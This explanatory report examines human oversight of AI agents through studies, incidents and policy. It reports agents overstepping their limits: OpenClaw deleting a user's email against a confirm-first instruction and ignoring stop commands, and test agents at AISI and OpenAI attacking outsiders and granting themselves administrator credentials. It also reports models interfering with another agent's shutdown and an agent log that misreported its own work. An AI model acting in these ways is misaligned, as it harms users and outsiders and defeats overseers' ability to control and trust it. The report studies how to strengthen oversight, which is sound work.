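Research on mind wandering makes a simple rule about fixations look even less promising. *Cognitive state monitoring for neuroadaptive information visualization* reports that people tend to make fewer and longer fixations when their thoughts drift from a text. A low fixation rate went with success in the pooled programming data, but during reading it can be a sign that the person has stopped taking in the text.

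Researchers also lack an objective way to check whether a detector is right. Bodonhelyi, Curinier and colleagues (2026) note in *Automatic Mind Wandering Detection in Educational Settings* that researchers still have to ask people whether their minds were wandering. They also warn that several detectors were tested on the same people whose data had trained them. The same overlap may have made the model of drivers' reaction times seem more accurate than it is.

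A more sensible detector would compare each user with their own past behaviour, a direction Dissanayake and colleagues also recommend. It would need many tasks with known outcomes from each user. These are hard to get at work because nobody knows at the time which silent defects the user has missed. The experiment provided at most two such tasks per person.

The main gaze results describe how participants' eyes moved, using rates and distances averaged over a whole task. They don't show whether a participant who missed the refund fault ever read the faulty line. Data on where participants looked might be more helpful.

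Finding out which line of code a user is reading requires an accurate eye tracker. *How Well Does Webcam Eye Tracking Work "in the Wild"?* (2026) tested an ordinary webcam method on about 500 people and found average errors of 2.4 to 3.7 cm for people without glasses and 2.9 to 5.0 cm for people with them. Lines of code on a laptop are roughly half a centimetre apart, so a webcam might show that a user is looking at the agent's window, but not which line they are reading.

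### Longer tasks and quieter keyboards

Time spent on a task distinguished success from failure much better than gaze did. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on silent-defect tasks they resolved and 5.8 minutes on those they missed. They were not typing for 62% of the time on resolved tasks, compared with 43% on missed ones. Applied to the average durations, these percentages mean that participants spent more than four of the five extra minutes not typing.

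Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that people may have used the pauses to read the code, go back to the requirements or think about unusual cases. Some of the difference may instead be the time it takes to fix a defect and test the new version, often while waiting for the agent. The extra time may therefore result from resolving defects as much as it helps people find them.

Extra time doesn't guarantee a better check. In the table of tasks, participants spent longer on the room bookings than on the billing program but resolved one defect instead of nine. Khojah and colleagues had 32 software practitioners review code written entirely by people, some of it falsely labelled as AI-generated. They looked at the labelled code for longer, by up to 60% for one 25-line passage, and many said they had reviewed it more thoroughly. But the length of their saccades did not change, which suggests that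 they read it in no more detail. The researchers had planted faults in the code but did not measure how many the reviewers found, so it is unknown whether the extra time helped.

### With other work to do

In the 1993 flight simulation, people who only had to watch the meters caught failures very efficiently. The programmers also had only one job, yet they missed most of the silent defects. This is probably because anyone who looks at a meter for long enough can see that its pointer is in the wrong place, while the programmers had to think about refunds to notice the refund fault.

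Participants also never had to stop an agent in the middle of an action. The faulty code did no harm while they thought about it, and they could take 10 minutes to find the defect. This kind of check suits code that waits for a person's approval, but it is far too slow when an agent is deleting files and a person has 10 seconds to stop it.

In the survey *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 69% of professional developers agreed that line-by-line review could not keep pace with the code agents produce, and 51% found it difficult to spot problems in code that looks plausible.

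A second task would probably make checking worse, but the experiment can't show by how much. People might lose little by dropping the general checks, which rarely found anything, but they would lose more if they no longer had quiet time to think of trying a refund. A second task would also make a quiet keyboard, the study's best sign of careful checking, less reliable, because the user could instead be watching a video or giving instructions to another agent.

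## Computer-use agents and approval prompts while the user does other work

The programmers in the gaze study checked one program at a time. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) had 12 people run three agent tasks at once in the first of three Microsoft Research experiments reported in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*. The participants used Magentic-UI, a computer-use agent, which operates a browser or desktop as a person would. It shows a written log of its steps next to a live view of the browser. Users can edit its plan or take over the browser at any point, and it asks for approval before doing something irreversible.

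### Three tasks at once

The participants worked for a large technology company and had used agents before, though not this one.

| Task | Wrong outcomes |
|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza from a particular restaurant in an online basket | 1 of 9 |
| Find every tuna appetizer on a recipe site and list them in a file | 5 of 10 |
| Work out what a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 |

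Overall, 16 of 31 outcomes were wrong, leaving out attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults.

In the one failed pizza order, the participant had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The agent logged that it had added three items, and the participant read this and believed it, but the basket contained only two. Checking the log more often would not have helped, because the log was wrong.

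In the aquarium task, the agent could not find the youth price in six attempts and used an estimate. Three participants noticed, but none reached the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family did not live in Washington State, which affects the price. Only two participants noticed this assumption. Magentic-UI had prompted one of them, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment.

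These results do not show how much harm the multitasking did, because nobody did the same tasks one at a time. Someone giving the aquarium task their full attention might also have missed the estimated price. To isolate the effect, researchers could show everyone the same recorded errors and vary only how many tasks each person supervises. The counts also include wrong outcomes that participants noticed but could not fix or did not mind, so they do not measure how many errors people missed.

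The interviews suggest that coming back to an agent is difficult. Eight of the 12 participants wanted to leave the agent running while they did something else, mostly because it was slow. But the log was long and repetitive, and one participant said that after missing a point, "it's hard for me to go back".

### A display that made people faster and more confident

The other two experiments tested better ways to present the agent's work. Instead of multitasking, participants imagined returning to a finished task and judged whether the agent's answer was correct.

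The second experiment compared three summaries: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with citations, and a "specification" that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants recognized 9 of 23 wrong answers as wrong with the flowchart, 12 of 23 with the citations, and 15 of 23 with the specification. Each summary was used with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. But participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process seemed reasonable, and a flowchart shows little except the process. It can show a sensible plan without revealing that the agent carried out one step badly.

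In the third experiment, the researchers compared the ordinary display with a redesigned one that linked the specification to the agent's log and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with each display, and had about five minutes per answer. Half the answers were wrong.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report the results as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a small correction for small samples. When participants correctly rejected an answer, they took an average of 271 seconds with the ordinary display and 230 with the redesigned one. Dividing the 41-second difference by the standard deviation of about 62 seconds gives 0.67, or 0.65 after the correction. The reported value is negative because the redesigned display took less time. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large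 one.

| Measure | Ordinary display | Redesigned display | g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to reject a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Share of all answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The published averages also imply that people found 13 of 24 errors with each display. Accuracy rose slightly with the redesigned display, from 35 to 37 of 48 answers, only because people had wrongly rejected two correct answers with the ordinary one. They found errors faster with the redesigned display, but they were also more confident about the 11 they missed.

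The speed result is uncertain because its interval includes zero. The interval for the effect on confidence barely excludes zero, and the calculation treats answers from the same 12 people as independent.

Green ticks may explain some of the extra confidence. The researchers prepared the list of requirements by hand and ticked each one that the agent had logged as met, even if the log was wrong. The pizza order with the missing item would therefore have got a tick too.

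Saving 41 seconds helps someone with a lot of finished work to review, but this kind of checking starts only after the agent has finished, which is too late to prevent an irreversible action.

### Watching an agent on manipulative websites

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, studied people who watched an agent work. They built 16 websites that imitated shops, social networks and video services. Each site contained one "dark pattern", a design that steers users into choices they would not otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box for sharing personal data.

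Each of the 22 participants did eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's computer-use agent, Operator, on the other eight by watching recordings they could pause. The researchers counted letting a recording play on as approval and skipping it as disagreement.

Tang and colleagues write that supervision reduced the manipulation in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their table shows an improvement in ten, no change in four (where everyone avoided the manipulation anyway) and a worse result in two. Averaged over all 16 tasks, people avoided the manipulation 72% of the time when they worked alone and 85% when they supervised Operator.

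Much of the 85% is probably due to Operator. In an earlier test without supervision, it avoided 11 of the 16 dark patterns and stopped to ask the user about the other five. If the recordings followed the same course, a supervisor could avoid those 11 just by letting the video play, and the average avoidance rate for them was 98%. For the five where Operator had asked for help, the rate was 54%. That is better than the 33% that people working alone managed on the same five, but the manipulation still succeeded almost half the time in the cases where human help mattered most.

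The researchers measured how often people avoided the manipulation, not how often they intervened. They report that people tended to intervene at the first sign of something unexpected, such as the agent accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them, and otherwise mostly went along with what it did. Skipping a task counted as avoiding the manipulation even if the participant had not noticed it. Skipping also had no penalty, so participants, like the remote vehicle operators, had little reason to avoid intervening. Someone who wanted the product would lose something by abandoning the purchase, so the experiment may overstate how much supervision helps.

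Supervision also seemed to narrow people's attention. Participants reported noticing nothing manipulative in 66% of the tasks they supervised, compared with 59% of those they did alone. This difference, about 12 tasks out of 176, could be due to chance. The interviews are more convincing, because several participants had looked only at the product or browser tab that the agent chose. One said of the alternatives, "I did not even see other ones."

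The display also divided attention. It showed the agent's written plan beside the live browser, and eight participants described switching between the two and often missing actions as a result. Thirteen had to guess why the agent acted as it did. Reading a plan and following a web page both need focal vision, so they compete even when the user has no other work.

### Why people stop reading approval prompts

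An approval prompt pauses an agent until the user allows or rejects its next action. This removes the time pressure, however long the user looks away. In the shared-folder example, a prompt before each deletion would have given the user a chance to save every contract.

The same approval prompt appears before safe and dangerous actions. It shows that the agent is about to act, but not that anything is wrong, so an error is still a silent failure that the user has to recognise. People also respond less over time to something that keeps happening without consequences, which psychologists call habituation. A user may read the first few prompts carefully but approve the fiftieth without reading it.

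Approving prompts without reading them can be reasonable. Suppose it takes 20 seconds to read a prompt properly and one action in 10,000 is dangerous. The user would spend about 55 hours reading for each dangerous action, so careful reading saves time only if the damage would take longer than that to repair. Some damage would take longer, though, and the user cannot tell which prompts matter without reading them.

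Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gives 93%. By contrast, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval.

A high approval rate does not prove that people are inattentive. If 97% of the actions are fine, a careful user would approve 97% of them. A plan also gives people more to disagree with than a single command does. To judge whether people are paying attention, we need to see how they respond to a command they should reject.

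Anthropic tested whether people reject dangerous commands in approval prompts. The 1,053 paid testers worked in a practice environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Anthropic's automatic check, a separate AI model that decides whether to let an action through, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

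| | Automatic check blocked it | Automatic check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those after 50 or more prompts. This drop is consistent with habituation, but the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

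Habituation during the session explains only a small part of the failure, because the testers let through about 83% of the early commands. They may have already had the habit of clicking, or failed to recognise the commands as dangerous. They may also have cared less because the code was not theirs. A comparison group whose only task was to judge the same commands would make the study easier to interpret.

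The figures come from a product announcement for the automatic check itself, so an independent replication would be valuable. The check did slightly worse in an earlier test, missing 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude Code had overstepped its instructions. Anthropic warned that the check could not replace careful human review of high-stakes work.

Many users had already turned off at least some approval prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can change almost anything on a computer. In August 2026, Anthropic made the automatic check the default for new sessions on several of its paid plans.

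When the automatic check blocks an action, Claude Code usually looks for a safer way to continue. It returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. A prompt at that point gives the user some evidence that something is wrong, so it is more like a signalled failure. People might well read these prompts more carefully, but Anthropic's test did not cover them.

### Do experienced users interrupt instead?

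People who approve fewer actions may be overseeing the agent less, or they may be letting it work and interrupting when needed. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has data on both. New users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Over the same range of experience, the share of turns that users interrupt rises from about 5% to 9%. (A turn is one instruction from the user and the work that follows.)

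The Decoder's article *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* concludes that experienced users do not intervene much more often. The intervention rate nearly doubles with experience, but experienced users still leave 91% of turns uninterrupted.

A rough calculation shows what the data would look like if users were simply replacing approvals with interruptions. Suppose users interrupt a share *m* of turns in sessions with approvals and a share *a* in sessions without them, and that experience affects only how often they choose each kind of session. If both kinds have equally many turns, then

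*0.8m + 0.2a = 5%* and *0.6m + 0.4a = 9%,*

which gives *m* = 1% and *a* = 21%. Anthropic could compare these numbers with its records. If users interrupt about equally often in both kinds of session, experienced users must be interrupting more for some other reason.

Several things could explain why experienced users interrupt more often. They may give the agent harder tasks, on which it makes more mistakes, or longer ones, which leave more time to interrupt. They are also the people who kept using the product, and they may differ from those who stopped. Some interruptions may only add information that the user forgot to give. The rise in automatic approval is also ambiguous, as Anthropic points out, because manual approval was the default and some users may have changed the setting to suit themselves.

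Interrupting is also harder to combine with other work. An approval prompt stops the agent until the user returns, but to interrupt, the user must notice the error while the agent keeps going. The 30-second gap between glances is therefore a problem again, and the stop command has to work.

A user who does check on a failing run will often have evidence of the error available. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. The median error began 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but the agents usually did nothing about it. An AI model did the analysis and no human supervised the runs, so it is unclear how often a person would have spotted the evidence in a fast-moving log.

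Some oversight may be moving to the planning stage. In a separate analysis of Claude Code sessions, Anthropic found that people make about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Together with the 39% rejection rate for plans, this suggests that users do pay attention when they can influence the whole task. But in the shared-folder example, a plan to delete duplicate files would have looked fine, because the agent went wrong only when it carried the plan out.

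Removing approval prompts may reduce oversight less than it seems, because people who click through them catch few dangerous actions anyway. But that does not mean users would catch the rest by interrupting the agent. To find out, researchers would have to plant errors in sessions without approval prompts and count how many users stop the agent in time.

### Does overseeing wear down the overseer?

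In their August 2026 paper, Mitchell and colleagues argue that oversight gets worse the longer people do it or, in their words, that "oversight degrades the overseer". Overseers need to stay alert, follow what the agent is doing, judge it critically and know the subject well. The more they leave to the agent, the less they practise these skills, and the less able they are to intervene when it fails. This is a version of the "irony of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983.

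They also describe a feedback loop. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems on users' approval, but a tired user may approve a plan because it is fluent and easy to skim. If developers treat that approval as a sign of good work, training will favour plans that are easy to skim, which makes the next overseer's job harder. This is a prediction, and they do not show that it has happened to an agent already in use.

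The evidence for the main argument varies in quality. It includes studies that link heavy AI use to weaker critical thinking and loss of skill, reports by programmers who feel distant from the code they review, and an early study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with an AI system. But the essay writers were not supervising an agent, and someone who feels less engaged may still catch as many errors. Testing the argument would require studies that measure how well the same people catch errors before and after months of using agents.

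It would also help to separate fatigue from loss of skill. The drop from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers is consistent with fatigue or habituation within a session, and a break might reverse it. Loss of skill takes longer and comes from no longer doing the work, so it could happen to someone who oversees nothing. The flight-simulation experiment that handed tasks back to people found no loss of skill but was too short to rule it out.

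To reduce fatigue, Mitchell and colleagues suggest breaks, rotating people between tasks, and letting an agent finish a logical unit of work before asking for a review. People could preserve their skills by regularly doing the work without AI. For important decisions, the system could ask users to record their own view before it shows them the agent's. Organisations could make sure that the person overseeing an agent does not benefit from approving its work, although this is impossible for someone using an agent alone.

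One of the more promising ideas is to plant known errors, or "canaries", in the agent's output and see whether the overseer catches them. A few canaries a month would give little information about one person, but an organisation could combine the results for all its staff. Canaries would also show people what they had missed, and this kind of feedback may have helped the programmers in the gaze study. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that an employer could misuse this monitoring to judge employees' performance.

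They answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while keeping track of a long plan. The second is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They reply that people need attention and judgement to use an explanation, and that explanations can create unwarranted trust. The Microsoft display supports the point about trust, because it left people more confident about the errors they missed. The third is that better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary, which they say depends on advances that nobody has yet demonstrated.

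The best reply to their argument is a stronger version of the second objection. Developers could give most of the reviewing to an automatic check, which does not get tired, instead of helping people review hundreds of actions. In Anthropic's test, adding the testers' judgement to the automatic check would have raised the number of dangerous commands caught only from 937 to 943. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend automatic checks and limits on what an agent may do without approval, so the disagreement is mainly about how much should be left to people.

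Anthropic's analysis of its check suggests leaving users to confirm what they intended. In most of the misses it examined, the check had detected the danger but misclassified it as something the user had agreed to. For example, asking an agent to "clean up" some code changes does not necessarily mean agreeing to let it overwrite the user's history. A tired or unpractised user may fail to work out what a command does but still knows what they wanted. A prompt could explain the consequence in plain words and ask whether the user intended it. Such prompts would have to be rare enough that people still read them.

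## The OpenClaw inbox incident and stop commands that do not work

Most of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command when an agent asked them to, but Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, noticed in February 2026 that an AI agent was deleting her email. From her phone, she told it to stop, but it continued until she ran to the computer hosting it and ended it there.

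The agent was OpenClaw, open-source software that people can connect to email and other services. According to PoweredbyAI's *A Meta AI security researcher said an OpenClaw agent ran amok* (2026), a repost of a TechCrunch article, Yue had asked it to go through an overfull inbox and suggest what to delete or archive. She had also told it to confirm before acting. Instead it began deleting emails at high speed, and the stop commands she sent had no effect. On 23 February she described on X how she had rushed to her Mac mini as if she were "defusing a bomb", in a post that IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* (2026) reproduces. (A Mac mini is a small desktop computer.)

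The agent had worked well on a test inbox for weeks, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, so Yue had some reason to trust it. Automation complacency often starts this way, but Yue was watching the deletions and trying to end them, so inattention does not explain why the stop came late.

### What the lost instruction explains

Yue's screenshots of her stop messages are good evidence that she sent them and that they failed. In another screenshot, which IBTimes UK quotes, she tells the agent afterwards that she couldn't stop it until she killed all the processes on the host (the Mac mini).

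The number of emails is less certain. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports hundreds, but in an AI-generated summary. The title of AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) mentions only an attempt to delete them.

The cause is even less certain. Yue says the agent lost her instruction during context compaction. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so when a long task fills that space, the software replaces the older text with a summary. If the summary leaves out "confirm before acting", the model continues without that rule. Her explanation is plausible, especially for a large inbox, but proving it would require the text the model was working from just before and just after the compaction.

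The agent's apology is weak evidence of what caused its actions. It replied to Yue, "I violated it. You're right to be upset." But she had already told it what it had done, and a language model can write a convincing admission without any record of what caused its earlier actions. The agent could also have written the same reply if it had had the instruction all along.

If Yue is right about the compaction, it explains why the deletions began but not why her stop messages failed. Those messages were new, so an earlier summary could not have removed them. The software may have held them back until the agent finished what it was doing, or the model may have read them and carried on. The agent may also have started a batch of deletions that no message could interrupt. A log with the time of each message and each deletion would help to distinguish these cases, which need different fixes.

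In its headline, PC Gamer (2026) blamed the incident on a "rookie error". Giving an agent access to a real inbox may well have been a mistake, but a stop control is meant for use when someone has made a mistake.

In a hypothetical example, an agent deletes one email a second. The user notices after 10 seconds, takes 5 to send a stop command from a phone, waits 15 to see whether it worked, and takes another 45 to reach the computer and end the process. By then the agent has deleted 75 emails, 60 of them after the user sent the stop command. A working command would have saved those 60. If the command had still failed but the phone had reported the failure at once, the user could have skipped the wait and saved 15.

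### Four ways to stop an agent

An agent consists of a model and a harness, the software that connects the model to files, accounts and tools. The model proposes an action, the harness carries it out and returns the result, and the model proposes the next one. A person can try to interrupt this loop at several points.

| Way to stop the agent | What has to work | What can continue afterwards |
|---|---|---|
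| Send the model a message | The harness delivers the message and the model obeys it | The action in progress; work the model has given to other agents |
| Send the harness a cancel signal | The signal reaches every process the agent has started | Requests already sent to other services; scheduled jobs; agents on other machines |
| Remove the agent's credentials | Each service rejects the old credentials | The agent itself; local work; requests that a service has already accepted |
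| Cut the power or network | Someone can reach the right machine or connection | Work on other machines; local programs, if only the network is down |

Sending a message is the easiest way to tell an agent to stop, but the least dependable. Many harnesses pass on new messages only between actions. If each action takes two seconds, the model may see the message almost at once, but if it has just started a five-minute script, it may not see the message for five minutes. Even then, the whole job stops only if the model obeys and tells any agents it has delegated work to.

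Relying on one agent to pass a stop command to another may be a weak point. Financial Express' *AI 'kill switch' explained* describes an experiment in which Knecht, Schaller and colleagues tested whether 17 AI models would interfere with the shutdown of another agent. The models interfered in 38.3% of runs with several agents, compared with 8.4% of control runs. These controlled tests do not show that agents in ordinary use resist shutdown, but they are a reason to send the stop command to each agent directly, through software that doesn't need a model's cooperation.

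With a cancel signal, the operating system can end a process regardless of what the model would have done next. Yue finally stopped OpenClaw this way, by ending all the processes. This is safer than closing a chat window, because a script that the agent started may keep running by itself.

Work can also continue on another system after an agent is stopped. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* gives the example of an agent that has sent a payment instruction. Stopping the agent may not cancel the payment, so the business has to check whether the payment is still pending. Similarly, a mail service that has accepted a request to delete 200 messages may finish deleting them after the agent has stopped.

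Removing an agent's credentials, such as passwords and access keys, shuts it out of the services it uses but leaves it running. Someone away from their computer with only a phone may be able to disconnect an agent through the email provider's security settings, though probably not quickly if they have never looked for the right page. Some services keep accepting a revoked access key until it expires, so an agent with a one-hour key might keep its access for most of that hour.

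Security specialists quoted in IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* recommend giving agents separate identities with limited permissions. An administrator can then cut off an agent without also locking out the employee who started it.

Cutting the power stops everything on one machine, but someone has to get to the machine, which is why Yue had to run. It can also leave a job half done, with some customer records updated and others not. Cutting the network stops an agent from reaching online services. If its model runs in a data centre, the agent also loses contact with the model, although a script already running on the local machine can continue.

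None of these methods reverses what the agent has already done. A user who stops an agent still has to find out which actions it completed and which can be undone.

### An hour to stop, days to notice

Organisations that run many agents at once can still stop them too late, even with good stop controls. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran a hacking exercise 122 times in July 2026 with internet access. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. One agent invented several identities and tried to persuade the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

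On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had ended all the runs and isolated the machines involved.

But the behaviour had started on 25 July, so it had gone on for between two and three and a half days. The hour AISI needed to stop the agents was less than 2% of the whole intervention time. AISI explains that general security monitoring detected the traffic after the fact, and that it had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran, which it is now adding.

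OpenAI took longer to find out that, during tests of their hacking ability, its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The dates in the table come from the two organisations' reports.

| | AISI | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' actions against outsiders | 25 to 28 July | Main attack on Hugging Face, 11 to 13 July |
| Alert that led to the response | 28 July | 19 July |
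| Agents stopped | Within an hour of the alert | Containment from 20 July; model family reported shut down by 23 July; one more version found and shut down on 29 July |

The alert on 19 July came eight days after the main attack began and six days after it ended. OpenAI states that later activity against its own systems, not Hugging Face's, triggered it. The next day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to replace some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after an attack it had disclosed on 16 July. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI discovered that it was responsible.

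OpenAI had a chance to stop the agents two weeks before the main attack. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged unusual scanning of the company's research network. The staff on call traced it to the same series of hacking tests and saw that agents were using an internal software store to exchange messages, but advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. They had noticed the activity but made the wrong decision about how to respond.

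Their decision was harder at the time than it looks in hindsight, because agents in a hacking test are supposed to probe computers, which made the alert ambiguous. However, stopping a test is usually far less disruptive than repairing the damage from a breakout, so even a small chance of a breakout can justify a stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs, and OpenAI accepts that some of them could have led to an earlier response.

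OpenAI also tried a partial stop. On 5 July, after the software store had crashed, staff found that agents had gained administrator access to it. They took the store offline and revoked the agents' credentials. The tests resumed on 7 July, and the next day agents were back on the internet. On 19 July, agents in a separate test recovered a key that let them create new administrator credentials for themselves, so revoking their existing ones would have been little use.

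AISI's one hour and OpenAI's several days do not show which organisation is better at stopping agents, because the two had different tasks. AISI had to end a single evaluation, and its agents had not broken into its other systems. OpenAI had to clean compromised computers and find every running version of a family of models. The version it found on 29 July shows why an organisation needs an up-to-date list of what is running before it has to shut anything down.

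### What rules and guidance require

Article 14 of the EU AI Act is the most direct legal requirement for a stop control. It covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Where appropriate, the person overseeing a system must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. Providers must also help that person stay aware of the tendency to rely on the system too much.

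These duties do not apply yet. An amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). An agent that tidies someone's personal inbox would probably not count as high-risk.

Article 14 sets no time limit for a stop and does not require testing the stop with people who are busy. But Article 9 requires providers to test that their systems comply, and a regulator could argue that people cannot "effectively" oversee a system they cannot stop before it does harm. It is not yet clear whether regulators will read it that way.

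In the United States, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large AI companies to keep the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off users and shut the system down. It would apply to systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing power, and to companies earning at least $500 million a year from them. It would let the government order a shutdown after a serious incident and fine a company up to $20 million for each day it failed to comply.

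The U.S. Congress lists the bill as H.R. 9917, introduced in the House on 23 July 2026. It had not become law by early October, when ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* reported that the Senate had blocked an attempt to fast-track a separate bill, the AI Emergency Button Act.

The Kill Switch bill provides for a check only after an order is issued. The company would confirm that it had carried out the order, and the government would verify this by audit or inspection. The bill sets no maximum time for a shutdown and does not require a drill beforehand. Its definition of an incident also excludes "structured testing", so companies could dispute whether the definition covers an attack like the one on Hugging Face, which began in a test and ended on someone else's servers.

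The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on 20 August 2026 recommending that organisations always be able to "pull the plug" on agents immediately, as Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*. The NCSC recognises that ending the agent's process may not be enough, and suggests controls that also restrict its network access and its connection to the model. It also recommends naming the people responsible for an agent, monitoring high-risk activity in real time and running early experiments in office hours, when more staff are around to watch. The advice is sensible, but it is voluntary and doesn't define "immediately" as a time limit that anyone can test.

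Some newer guidance comes closer to calling for proof that stop controls work. On 16 October, three US agencies recommended that operators check that shutdown mechanisms work before restarting agents after an incident, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Financial Express reports that a California executive order of 18 September calls for recommendations on emergency shutoffs and for independent experts to verify them continually. Both checks are on the mechanism, so a system could pass even if the only person who knew how to shut it down was asleep.

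Sometimes an AI system can't be stopped because no one has the legal authority to stop it. Financial Express also reports on a paper by Oren Perez, who looked for a usable way to stop the system in 1,213 AI incidents and found none in about 80% of them. In four out of five of those cases, the means that was missing was legal rather than technical, which implies that about 16% of all the incidents lacked a technical means of stopping the system. By contrast, Yue had the right to stop her own agent but could not do it from where she was.

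### Drills that include a busy person

Several writers have proposed that organisations rehearse a shutdown before they give an agent real access. Tsipursky, in *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, describes such a rehearsal for network companies. An employee gives a test agent several harmless simulated changes to make, including a queued message and a queued account update. Halfway through, the employee withdraws the agent's permission. Someone then checks independently that the queued actions stopped, the credentials no longer work, any delegated tasks ended and the logs recorded all of this.

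Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* adds that the agents should work as a team during the drill, because testing them one at a time can miss what they do together. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* proposes a standard that people must be able to prevent, interrupt or contain unauthorised actions within the time the mission requires.

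This is a better standard than a fixed legal time limit, because a bank transfer and a draft report have different time budgets. A law could instead require the provider to state the time budget for each kind of harm and show how often people manage to stop the agent within it.

In Tsipursky's drill, the employee knows when to stop the agent. That tests how the system responds but leaves out noticing the problem and deciding to stop the agent, which took most of the time at AISI and OpenAI. A fuller drill would plant a harmless error when the user does not expect it, during their normal work. The organisers would record when the error began, when the user first tried to stop the agent, when the last action finished and how many actions happened in between. In some trials, the user should be away from their desk with only a phone.

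One successful drill proves little. If the true failure rate is *f*, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. A stop command that fails nearly 14% of the time would still pass 20 drills in a row about 5% of the time. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5% takes 59 successes in a row. A single user is unlikely to run that many drills, but a company that sells an agent to thousands of people could run them before release.

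## Dead-man controls and the touch-release robot study

Summer Yue had to run to her computer because her agent would keep working until someone stopped it. A machine with a dead-man control runs only while a person holds down a lever, pedal or button, so it stops if they let go, faint or walk away. Nobody has to find the control in an emergency, because a hand or foot is already on it.

In the four-stage model of an intervention, a dead-man control shortens the moving stage but does little to help the operator notice a problem. The operator in Tempe could have held down a switch for the whole trip while looking away from the road.

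### Trains that check on the driver

A simple dead-man pedal on a train can fail because an unconscious driver's leg may be heavy enough to hold it down. Vigilance devices address this by requiring the driver to act periodically. In the older design that the encyclopedia article *Dead-man's vigilance device* describes, the driver has to release the control briefly and press it again at set intervals. According to Railway News' *The Ultimate Safety Net* (2025), these devices cover emergencies such as cardiac arrest and microsleep, when a driver can't respond to signals.

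American locomotives use a version of the dead-man control called an alerter. The Code of Federal Regulations (*49 CFR 229*) defines it as a device that starts a series of lights and sounds if the driver does not adjust the controls for a set time. If the driver still does not respond, the alerter brakes the train to a stop.

FindLaw reproduces the rule that sets this time. Moving the throttle, sounding the horn or any of four other actions can restart the timer, and so can a reset button. The time allowed depends on speed:

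*t = 2400 ÷ v,*

where *t* is in seconds and *v* is in miles per hour. A train at 60 mph gets 40 seconds, and one at 30 mph gets 80. In both cases it travels two-thirds of a mile, or about 1.1 km, before the alarm sounds. The formula therefore fixes how far a train can go without any sign of life from its driver. (The rule allows an error of 10 seconds either way, and gives trains below 20 mph about two minutes.)

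The same idea could work for AI agents. With a 40-second timer, an agent that deletes a file every 2 seconds can delete 20 files before it has to check for a user, while one that deletes ten files a second can delete 400. A limit of 20 deletions would give the same protection at either speed.

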